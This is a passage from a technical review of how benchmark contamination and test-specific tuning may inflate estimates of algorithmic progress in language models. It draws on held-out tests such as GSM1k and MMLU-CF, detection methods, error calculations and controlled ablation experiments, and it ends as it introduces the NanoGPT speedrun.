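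The gain from leakage also depends on the type of test. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, where a model must write out a solution. Up to 10 copies made little difference, but around 100 raised scores to near the maximum. The gain vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers. These models had at most 344 million parameters, and a larger one might need fewer copies.

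Leakage can also bias k, the slope of capability on compute. Bordt and colleagues found that including four copies of a question in the training data raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 in one with 1.6 billion, when both were trained on the same amount of text. Meta also trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text. If the larger models memorised more test questions, the slope estimated from this family is too steep, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. With frontier capability rising by 0.55 points a year and compute growing 4.1× a year, lowering k by a tenth would raise the estimated rate from about 6× to about 9× a year. The effect on Llama may be much smaller, because models can forget leaked questions over such long training runs.

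### When the questions come back reworded

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded test questions in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched all the post-training data and 1% of the pre-training text, and used another language model to judge the closest matches. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

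Researchers added reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR to the fine-tuning data of three models. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models fine-tuned without the reworded questions. So a researcher could remove every question with a known duplicate and still get an inflated score.

The team call this rate of contamination realistic because each question had four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, which matches their estimate for MBPP. But Olmo 3's post-training data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment also included duplicates of half the benchmark's questions at once, so they made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the comparison model got worse during training. The figure is therefore better evidence of the effect contamination can have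 than of its usual effect.

The gain from contamination sometimes extends to other tests. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%. The boundary between contamination and useful practice is therefore unclear, at least for programming.

### Why detection misses cases

The simplest way to detect contamination is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such searches need access to the training data and miss most reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published filters on the duplicates they had found. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 11%. Together, they removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

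A search that accepts similar words as well as exact matches flags more test questions as possibly contaminated. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes such a tool, lists 36 questions that only the looser search flagged. But two texts can also be similar because they cover the same subject, so somebody has to check the matches.

A second approach doesn't need access to the training data, only to the probability the model gives each word (or part of a word) in a text. A text the model has never seen will usually contain a few words with very low probabilities, while even the least likely words in a memorised text will have fairly high ones. One test, Min-K%, therefore looks for memorised text by averaging the probabilities of only the least likely words.

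Checking whether a model assigns high probability to benchmark text fails to detect contamination if the model learned a reworded version, and it can't show contamination if the text is so ordinary that any good model would predict it. Many companies also do not publish these probabilities. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, cite evidence that post-training with reinforcement learning can hide the signs of contamination.

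Even a good detector does not directly show how much a score is inflated. Comparing a model's accuracy on questions it seems to have seen with its accuracy on the rest might overstate the inflation. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy questions are probably more likely to recur online, and the model might do better on them anyway. It recommends matching the two groups of questions by difficulty, using the results of other models known to be uncontaminated.

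### Whether newer models gain more

One way to test whether contamination helps newer models more is to compare models trained before a benchmark came out with models trained afterwards. Xiao and Cheng tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, but nine of the benchmarks had no model old enough to be clean. In a larger set of 69 models, the few clean ones were old and weak, and the estimated effect of contamination on GSM8K changed sign depending on how the researchers averaged it.

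They therefore subtracted each model's accuracy on reworded questions from its accuracy on the originals, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model. They first tried this on models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. The estimated inflation averaged 19 points for models trained on the test set, and about zero for models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training set.

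Across 47 public models and four benchmarks, the median difference was zero, and 95% of the differences were no larger than 3.5 points. The largest was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Ranking the models by their scores on reworded questions gave almost the same order as before, with a correlation of 0.997.

The individual differences are better evidence for a small bias than the ranking is, because a ranking can be nearly correct while the estimated rate is badly wrong. In the researchers' simulation, half of the models could gain about 16 points on half of the questions before the order changed much. Averaged over all the questions, that is a gain of about 8 points, roughly what doubling the compute would add on MMLU.

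The method also missed models that had trained on the reworded questions, although a second comparison with newly written questions detected them. It would not detect training on the test task, which helps equally with both versions of a question. The models tested date from about 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about models with the heavier post-training of 2025 and 2026.

### Tests made from Wikipedia

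Ho and colleagues (2024) mostly avoided these problems by testing how well models predict text. But two of their three benchmarks, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, come from Wikipedia, which is in most large training corpora. Early models in their data typically trained only on a benchmark's own training set, while later ones trained on web text that could include the test articles, so any inflation in measured performance would tend to grow over time.

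Tests that score how well a model predicts the solution text are also more sensitive to leakage than tests that require a written answer. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, adding one copy of the MATH test to the training data hardly changed how many problems the models solved. But almost all of the models then predicted the solutions better than the limit that the fitted scaling law gives for an uncontaminated model with unlimited compute. No compute saving could therefore match the effect of that one copy on this measure.

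The long period that Ho and colleagues studied limits the bias from leakage. If leakage had lowered the perplexity of the latest models by 10%, about as much as a year of better methods would, the eleven years of apparent progress would include only ten years of real progress, and the corrected halving time would be 9.2 months instead of 8.4. That fits with how little the estimate changed when models known to have trained on test text were excluded.

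### How much to lower an estimate

The evidence on verbatim leakage mostly supports Rohin Shah's guess that contamination has not inflated Scher's catch-up rates by much. Models forget leaked text, and Xiao and Cheng found little difference between public models. Reworded leakage in post-training is a more open question because few developers publish the data researchers would need to check for it.

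Over-optimisation for benchmarks is a separate concern. Anson Ho lowers estimates only slightly to allow for it, because models do generalise to some extent. In a note to his Epoch AI article, he says that Ajeya Cotra lowered her estimate of software progress partly because of over-optimisation, and that Tom Davidson used a similar argument in his work on AI takeoff speeds. A slight reduction would not have been enough on MMLU or GSM8K for the models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested.

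The correction depends on whether practice on test tasks raised scores once, in late 2023, or has kept inflating them since. If it inflated scores once, by as much as a doubling of compute would, correcting for it over three years of data lowers an estimate of 6× a year to about 4.8×. If the inflation grows by that much every year, as developers train models on new kinds of task, the estimate falls to 3×. Millidge's description of the industry suggests that the inflation is still growing. He says AI companies now pay experts to write questions and worked answers for particular skills, and build copies of popular websites for models to practise on. But he has no figures for how much this raises scores, and some of the gain will be real ability at tasks that customers want done.

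## Checking the rate on held-out tests

Developers cannot have trained a model on the questions of a held-out test, because the questions are private or newer than the training data. If contamination has inflated newer models' scores on public benchmarks, a held-out test should give a slower yearly rate. To find out, a researcher:

- chooses a test that has stayed private, or that is newer than the training data of every model in the comparison
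- scores old and new models on this test and on the public benchmark, with the same prompts
- measures on each test how much scores rise with compute, and how far newer models lead at equal compute
- calculates a yearly rate from each test and compares the two.

A held-out test is rarely exactly as difficult as the public one, so comparing scores is not enough. Suppose that on the public benchmark newer models score 12 points higher at equal compute, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. Better methods then appear to have cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 10^(12/20), or about 4. On a harder held-out test, every model might score lower and both figures might halve, to 6 and 10 points, but the estimated factor would still be about 4. If the newer models' advantage fell to 3 points while a tenfold increase in compute still added 10, the factor would be only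 about 2.

Most studies report only how much scores drop on the held-out test, so readers have to work out the effect on the estimated rate of progress themselves.

### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | The closed half of MMLU-CF; FrontierMath | Outsiders cannot inspect the questions, and testing a company's model means sending them to the company |
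| Questions newer than the training data | LiveCodeBench, LiveBench | The questions soon become old, and new batches may be harder |
| A fresh copy of an old benchmark | GSM1k, a copy of GSM8K | Practice on the same type of problem still helps |
| Benchmarks that developers do not report | SimpleBench, WeirdML | Developers have less reason to tune for them, but the questions may still have leaked |

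### A fresh copy of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned new problems in the style of GSM8K for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The problem writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 passed this and later checks.

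The copy of GSM8K seems to be about as hard as the original. When people had to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on text older than GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets, though both are probably too weak at mathematics for this to be strong evidence.

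The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, lost little or nothing. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has seen the test.

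The bias in the rate therefore depends on which models an estimate uses. Small open models like Phi can set a new low for compute on Scher's lines, while the 6× estimate follows the most capable models, which showed the least inflation.

Leakage may explain only a little of even a small model's performance. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

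Training on similar problems could explain more of Phi-2's performance, and it would raise scores just as much on a newly written version of the test. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison, newer models scored 19 points higher than older ones on GSM8K at equal compute, until the researchers gave every model the same training on such problems. That lead is more than twice the largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k.

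A fresh copy of a test also stays held-out only until its problems are published. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k's problems by June 2025, so it should not count as held-out for models trained since then.

### A private version of MMLU

In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test modelled on MMLU. They published 10,000 questions and kept another 10,000 private. All the questions came from public websites, so models may have seen the originals. To make memorised answers less useful, the team reworded the questions, shuffled the options, and replaced one option with "None of the other choices" in about half the questions.

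GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the private test. Contamination probably accounts for a small part of that 14.6-point drop. The team also tested three models on the questions before rewriting them, and those scores let us split the drop into parts.

| Part of the drop, in points | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 8.2 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Rewording and shuffling | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
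| "None of the other choices" | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Total | 14.6 | 13.2 | 11.0 |

Rewording and shuffling should hardly affect a model that can work out the answer, so the row for those changes is the best guide to memorisation of the web questions. The effect is about 2 points for all three models, and inflation that is equal across models does not bias the rate. The top row could include the effect of leaked MMLU questions, but Zhao and colleagues also deliberately chose harder questions. Theirs centre on level 6 of a difficulty scale from 0 to 9, while almost a third of MMLU's questions are below level 4.

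Comparing models with similar MMLU scores avoids the problem that the two tests differ in difficulty. If leakage had inflated the MMLU scores of newer models more, those models should do worse on the private test than older models with the same MMLU score.

| Model | Released | MMLU | MMLU-CF, private half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 68.9 | 52.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 70.5 | 58.3 |
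| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 68.4 | 57.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 70.9 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | June 2024 | 70.5 | 58.1 |

The oldest model does worst, and the other four are within a point of one another. This group shows no sign that leaked questions account for more of the MMLU score in newer models.

### From MMLU-CF scores to a rate

The scores from Zhao and colleagues are enough to calculate a rough rate, though they did not calculate one themselves. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the 70B model took ten times as much compute as the 7B model. That tenfold increase added 23.6 points on MMLU (from 45.3 to 68.9) and 12.8 points on the private test (from 39.4 to 52.2).

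Llama 3 8B came out nine months after Llama 2 70B and took about 14% less compute. On MMLU it scored 0.5 points lower, and on the private test 5.1 points higher. The saving is therefore

MMLU: 10^(−0.5/23.6) / 0.86 = 1.1×

MMLU-CF: 10^(5.1/12.8) / 0.86 = 2.9×

These correspond to yearly rates of about 1.15× and 4.2×. For this pair, the held-out test gives the faster rate, the opposite of what contamination would produce.

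The scores above come from prompts with five worked examples. Without examples, the private test gives 6.8× a year instead of 4.2×, so the exact figure is not reliable. The slope of score against model size still looks reasonable. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, seven models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, gains about 13.8 points on the private test for each tenfold increase in size.

Llama 2 may be bad at the altered format. Newer models have probably had more practice with multiple-choice questions, which would help them on the private test too. So the comparison is evidence against leaked answers, but it does not separate general ability from practice on the test task.

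Another pair gives the opposite result. Llama 3.3 70B came out about eight months after Llama 3 70B and has the same number of parameters. It scored 4.3 points higher on MMLU, a gain that would take 1.5 times as much compute at the Llama 2 slope and so suggests progress of 1.9× a year. On the private test it scored 0.1 points lower, so the apparent gain disappears. Leakage could explain this, but the MMLU scores may also come from different prompts. Zhao and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 70B's score of 86.0 came from a prompt that let the model reason before answering, and Llama 3.3's 86.3 may have too.

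### The "densing law"

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured efficiency by the number of parameters a model needs. They trained a series of small reference models and estimated how large a reference model would have to be to match each model they evaluated. A model's "density" is this effective size divided by its actual size. A 4-billion-parameter model that matches a 12-billion-parameter reference has a density of 3.

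Among 29 open base models released since early 2023, the highest density grew according to

ln ρ = 0.0073t + B

where ρ is the highest density at time t, measured in days, and B is a constant. Density therefore doubled about every 95 days, or grew about 14× a year.

Density leaves out the amount of training text, so this rate does not measure algorithmic progress as defined in terms of training compute. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3, fourteen months later, on 15 trillion. If training text in general had grown that fast, about 7.6× a year, a 14-fold annual fall in parameters would have cut training compute by only about 1.9× a year.

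Xiao and colleagues used five public benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. They left out chat models because the examples used to train them may resemble the tests. They recognised that many base models also learn from such examples in pre-training, but did not correct for this. They planned to do so in future work, using newly built tests.

The scores of the two Llama models allow a small check of this kind. Based on a line through the scores of Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3 8B performs like a Llama 2 model with 67 billion parameters on MMLU and one with 175 billion on the private test. Relative to Llama 2 70B, density therefore grew 8.3-fold and 22-fold in nine months, doubling about every 90 and 62 days. The MMLU figure is close to the published 95 days, and the private test gives a shorter doubling time. But this is only one pair of chat models, and the estimate of 175 billion extends the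 line well beyond the largest Llama 2 model.

### Questions newer than the training data

Zhao and colleagues describe two benchmarks that keep adding questions. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contest sites, and some models, including DeepSeek's, do worse on the newer problems. LiveBench takes questions from recent math competitions, research papers and news articles. Its frequent updates keep contamination out but make testing expensive.

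A model may score lower on newer questions because older ones were in its training data or because the newer ones are harder. A researcher can estimate the effect of difficulty by testing an older model whose training ended before any of the questions appeared. Suppose a newer model scores 60% on questions from before its training ended and 45% on later ones, while the older model scores 40% and 32%. The older model's score falls by 8 points, so difficulty may explain 8 points of the newer model's 15-point drop. The other 7 could be inflation from contamination. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, 7 points of inflation would look like the gain from using 2.2 times as much compute.

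A researcher estimating a rate should use only questions newer than every model's training data. This requires running old models again on recent questions, which is impossible if a company has withdrawn the models. Scores from old leaderboards cannot replace the missing results, because models tested in different years answered different questions.

### Benchmarks that laboratories do not report

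Ho and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that developers tune their models for particular benchmarks or report only the best scores. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had published a score on it. If tuning matters, a model should look more capable on these benchmarks than on others.

Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the team used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. That left nine reported benchmarks, and they added the ten unreported ones with results for the most models. They then estimated every model's capability score separately from each group.

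Two separate estimates have no common scale, so the groups must share at least one benchmark, called an anchor, whose difficulty and slope stay fixed in both estimates. The team added each benchmark in turn to both groups as the anchor, then averaged the difference between each model's two capability estimates over all models and anchors. On average, estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks.

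The team used a permutation test to see how often a difference this large would arise by chance. For each anchor, they:

- divided the remaining benchmarks at random into two groups of equal size
- added the anchor to both groups
- estimated the models' capabilities from each group and recorded the difference
- repeated this 100 times.

The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 across anchors and averaged 0.22. None of the differences was significant by the usual standard of 0.05.

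Ho and colleagues' benchmark counts are inconsistent. They name 9 and 10 benchmarks, which makes 19, but then refer to 20 anchors and 40 capability estimates for each model. Nine of the reported benchmarks in their list date from 2024 or later, so 19 anchors and 38 estimates are probably correct. They also describe 0.12 units as a sixth of a year of progress. At their main estimate of 0.55 units a year, it is 2.6 months, or more than a fifth of a year. A sixth would fit the faster pace of 0.69 units a year that they found after April 2024.

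### What a gap of 0.12 could do to the rate

In the 6× estimate, the quality of methods rises by 0.297 units a year and the slope k is 0.168. As an extreme case, suppose that the oldest models had no inflation and that all 0.12 units appeared within one year. The corrected rate for that year is

e^((0.297 − 0.12)/0.168) = 2.9×

The rate would be 4.1× if the gap built up evenly over two years, and would stay at 6× if the gap was the same for old and new models. The result is therefore compatible with no bias and with a bias that halves the rate.

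Ho and colleagues averaged the gap over all models, but the bias depends on whether the gap grows with release date. Plotting each model's gap against its date would test this more directly.

With only 19 benchmarks, a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no gap. If random differences are roughly normal, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that a gap would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant. A gap of 0.2 that arose in a single year would cut the rate from 6× to 1.8×, and the test could easily have missed it. Repeating the test with 19 anchors does not give 19 independent tests, because every run uses the same benchmarks.

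Because of how the groups were defined, this tests for tuning and selective reporting more than for leakage. The reported group includes LiveBench, which replaces its questions, and a private version of FrontierMath, while some unreported benchmarks may have public questions that leaked by accident. The limit to 2024 and later also excludes GSM8K, MMLU and the other old benchmarks whose questions have had the most time to spread.

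The method of estimating capability can also hide inflation. If tuning raised every model's score on a reported benchmark equally, the method would treat the benchmark as easier and show no gap, but the estimated rate would not be affected. However, newer models are usually more capable, so if tuning helped them more, the method could treat reported benchmarks as ones where scores rise more steeply with capability. The inflation would then show mainly in models that break the pattern, such as small recent ones.

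The next step would be to estimate the yearly rate from the unreported benchmarks alone. This is difficult because the slope k comes from the Llama families, and Llama and Llama 2, which date from 2023, probably have few useful scores on hard benchmarks made later.

### How many questions a test needs

A score based on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of questions the model gets right. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of 164 questions and a score of 50%, for which the standard error is about 4 points.

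When two models answer different questions, their variances add. When they answer the same questions, the difference is more precise, because hard questions tend to lower both scores. If d is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right, and Δ is the difference in their scores, the standard error of the difference is

√((d − Δ²)/n)

The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for an older model that scores 50% and a newer one that scores 60%, with d set to 30%.

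| Quantity | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The older model's score | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| The newer model's lead, on different questions | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| The newer model's lead, on the same questions | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Its lead on a public test minus its lead on a held-out test | 7.6 | 2.4 |

The bottom row matters for contamination, and assumes that both tests have the stated number of questions and that the models behave similarly on both. With 1,000 questions in each, an inflation of 5 points is just over two standard errors and would usually be noticeable. With 100, it would be too small to distinguish from noise. On GSM1k, where a single model answers two different sets of roughly 1,200 questions, the standard error of the drop is about 2 points for a model that gets half of them right. A 2-point drop in one model could therefore be chance, while the 8-point drops are too large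 for that to be likely.

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, the 5.4-point error on a 100-question test corresponds to 0.27 orders of magnitude of compute. The ratio of two compute figures has an error of about 0.42 orders of magnitude, even when Epoch AI grades both "Confident". The combined error is 0.50 with 100 questions and 0.43 with 1,000, so lengthening the test beyond about 1,000 questions does little to improve the rate estimated from a matched pair.

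These formulas treat questions as independent, but several questions about the same passage carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and so do repeated answers to one question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clusters, and *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, cites evidence that the correct error can be more than three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true ones 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The usual remedy is to resample whole clusters, as with models from the same paper.

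### The sample problem returns

Held-out tests reduce contamination, but they often have fewer questions and usually have results for fewer old models. People write new tests to challenge current models, so older models may score close to zero. A fresh copy of an old benchmark is too easy for the best current models, which get nearly everything right.

MMLU-CF avoids part of this problem because it has 10,000 private questions and scores for more than 40 models. But those models were released within about a year and a half, and only some belong to families with known compute. A researcher who re-estimates the rate from them will therefore get an interval as wide as those from earlier small samples.

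The effect of contamination is easier to measure than the rate itself. For a matched pair, the saving is

saving = (F₁/F₂) × 10^(lead/slope)

where F₁ and F₂ are the older and newer models' training compute, the lead is the newer model's score minus the older one's, and the slope is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. The same compute ratio enters the public and the held-out estimate, so dividing one by the other removes it:

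public saving / held-out saving = 10^(public lead/public slope − held-out lead/held-out slope)

The ratio for Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B is about 0.4. An error in either model's compute figure would change this ratio only if it affected the slopes.

A researcher can measure the bias on the few models with scores on both public and held-out tests, and use it to correct a rate from the larger public sample. Suppose the public sample gives 6× a year. If a smaller set of models gives 5× on public benchmarks and 4× on held-out ones, the corrected rate is 6 × 4/5, or 4.8×. This assumes that contamination affected the smaller set as much as the rest. The two Llama comparisons differ even in the direction of the correction, so a usable estimate would require many more comparisons.

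## Training old and new methods side by side

Llama 2 and Llama 3 differ in their design, training data and post-training, so a comparison between them can't show which change saved the compute. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models themselves with an old method and a new one, at several levels of compute. They plot performance against compute for each method and find how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. The ratio is the new method's efficiency gain. The models are a matched pair, and the researchers know exactly how much compute each used and what data it was trained on. The drawback is that the experiments are small. Those in this section used at most about 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, roughly a ten-millionth of what the largest models take.

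### Replacing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain implied by a 2024 scaling law that included a time term. They began with ablations, putting older components back into a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters to see how much more compute it then needed. For each variant, they tried several learning rates, which set how far the model adjusts its parameters at each step, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

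| Change from old to new | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67× |
| A newer way to mark the position of each token | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function, the formula applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for lowering the learning rate | Under 1.05× |

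These gains are generally smaller than those reported in the papers that introduced the methods. Later papers that used these methods as baselines also found smaller gains.

Multiplying the separate gains together overstates the total gain. The team built a "retro" transformer with four old components. Multiplying their separate effects gave an expected efficiency loss of 3.55× relative to the modern transformer, but the measured loss was 1.33×. Similarly, the separate gains multiply to 21.7× for the step from an LSTM, the main kind of language network before transformers, to a modern transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9×. The team's explanation is that old components work worse in a modern design than they did alongside the components of their own time.

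Even the measured figures depend on how the researchers analyze the training curves. Fitting smooth lines through many runs gives 1.33×, while using individual curves gives 2.7×.

The team relied on other papers for some changes it did not test, estimating gains of about 2× from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3× from better data and 1.6× from better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Even with these included, the total was under 100×, which left most of the 22,000× unexplained.

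### Gains that grow with compute

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. The team trained both at eight sizes, up to 11 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the transformer. The runs used about 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷.

The modern transformer's lead over the retro one stayed about the same at every scale, but its lead over the LSTM grew. Epoch AI read the first version of the paper as showing a lead over the LSTM of 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

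A simple pair of scaling laws shows how this can happen. With compute C, let the loss be

old method: L = E + a/C^α

new method: L = E + b/C^β

where E is again the loss that no amount of compute removes. If the new method uses C, the gain is

gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale when α and β are equal, and it grows with C when β is larger. The measured values of α and β imply that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.6.

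Gundlach's team found one other gain that depends on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use extra compute mainly for larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. The team calculated the gain from this correction rather than measuring it, and it stays below 10× for most of the range up to 10²⁴ FLOP.

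If much of the gain depends on scale, a single yearly rate can mislead. The team calculates that if developers kept using the same modern design and only increased compute, the design's advantage over an LSTM would still grow by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would not grow. A trend measured from an old starting point could therefore continue without any new inventions. Developers with little compute would also have gained much less from the switch to transformers than the largest companies did.

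### Extending the curves to the frontier

To compare their results with the 22,000× figure, the team extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for frontier compute in 2023. In the paper's first version, switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed 725× at that scale, rebalancing model size and training text contributed 3.7×, and everything else contributed 2.6×. A later revision changed these results considerably.

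| Result | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the LSTM, at the smaller scale | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Gain over the LSTM, at the larger scale | 26× | 29× |
| Total gain, extended to 2023 frontier compute | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Remaining gap to 22,000× | 3.2× | 6.5× |

Both measured gains rose in the revision, but the extrapolated total fell by half. The gain grew 4.1-fold between the two scales in the first version and 3.7-fold in the revision. If the revision used the same two scales, that small change alone would lower the total by about 30%.

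In his article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho mainly objects that the team drew conclusions about models at 10²³ FLOP from runs that stopped five orders of magnitude lower. For the LSTM, the gap is six orders. If the gain starts at 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and grows 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, it reaches about 13,000× at 10²³ FLOP. If it grows 2.2-fold, a rate that would be hard to distinguish from 2.6-fold in such small runs, it reaches about 4,500×. In the revision, the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and got totals from 485× to 35,860×.

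The yearly rate is much less uncertain than the total, because the total covers 11 years. The range from 485× to 35,860× is equivalent to 1.8× to 2.6× a year, with a central figure of 2.1×. Ho and colleagues' rate of about 2.8× is above that range. The remaining gap of 6.5× understates the difference between the two studies, because a halving time of 8 months gives 22,000× in about nine and a half years and would give about 93,000× over 11 years.

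The LSTM's tuning is another weak point. Published work offers little guidance on how to scale LSTMs, and the settings can matter a lot. When the team turned off dropout, a standard precaution against memorising small data sets, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings at larger sizes might make the gap grow more slowly. Other estimates give the extrapolation some support at moderate scales, though they are lower. For 2017, the extrapolation gives a gain of about 91× from the switch to transformers, while Ho and colleagues estimated 60× and another study estimated 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. All three are well above the 6× to 8× seen in the smallest runs.

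Critics also complained that the team tested only a few components, whereas recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 combine dozens of newer ones. Gundlach replied that those methods came after 2023 and so could not explain an estimate that ends in 2023. This is a fair defence, but it also means the results cannot be used to judge estimates for 2024 to 2026. Ho points out that models improved a lot in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and gains from scale would not explain that improvement. He thinks better data is the more likely reason.

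### Data against model recipes

Gundlach's team could not compare training data sets in the same way, because loss depends on the test text. A model will do well at predicting the kind of text it was trained on, such as web pages or books, even if another data set is better overall.

Another experiment, published in 2026, dealt with this by scoring models on benchmarks. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public data set and one published model recipe, meaning the network design, the optimiser and the training settings. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the data sets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models with old recipes on new data and with new recipes on old data, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute.

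They gave every model the same tokenizer and context length. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one that best balanced parameters and training text, judged by its loss on withheld text from its own data set. They measured capability with OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed for the same score by 12.0×, and six years of improvements in training recipes reduced it by 3.7×. These are equivalent to yearly reductions of 1.51× and 1.24×. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the two gains combined.

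The two gains seem to overlap. Multiplying them would give 44×, or 1.87× a year, but a direct comparison of the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 recipe and data showed a gain of 1.57× a year, or only 15× in total. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. That does not guarantee that the gains multiply when converted into compute. The scores are also noisy, and the researchers trained each model in the full grid of combinations only once.

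The split probably depends on scale as well. The researchers think that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large models can tolerate more of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it many times. On the other hand, some changes to model recipes matter mainly because they keep large runs stable or make long contexts practical, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures almost none of that benefit.

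### Whether newer data suit the test

Contamination could inflate the 12.0× estimate for data, and the published account does not describe a search for leaked questions. The 3.7× estimate for recipes is less vulnerable to contamination. Models trained on the same data set with old and new recipes had the same chance of exposure to any leaked questions, so most of the effect should cancel out.

Training data that resembles the test is probably a bigger problem than leaked questions. Developers of recent data sets often train a filter to keep text they expect to improve performance, which they judge partly by benchmarks. Such a filter can favour text that reads like school questions and answers. The match with the test mattered in the researchers' own results, where The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText.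 The researchers suggest that such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

If the data's resemblance to the test accounted for a factor of 2 in the 12-fold gain, the yearly gain from data would fall from 1.51× to 1.35×. Researchers could check this by scoring the same models on several kinds of newly written questions, or by giving every model the same practice on the test task before scoring it, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. Either check is easy in a controlled experiment because the researchers have all the models.

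### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Under the rules in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, entrants must use eight H100 chips to reach a loss of 3.28 or less on withheld text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The target matches the loss that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reached in his reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters.

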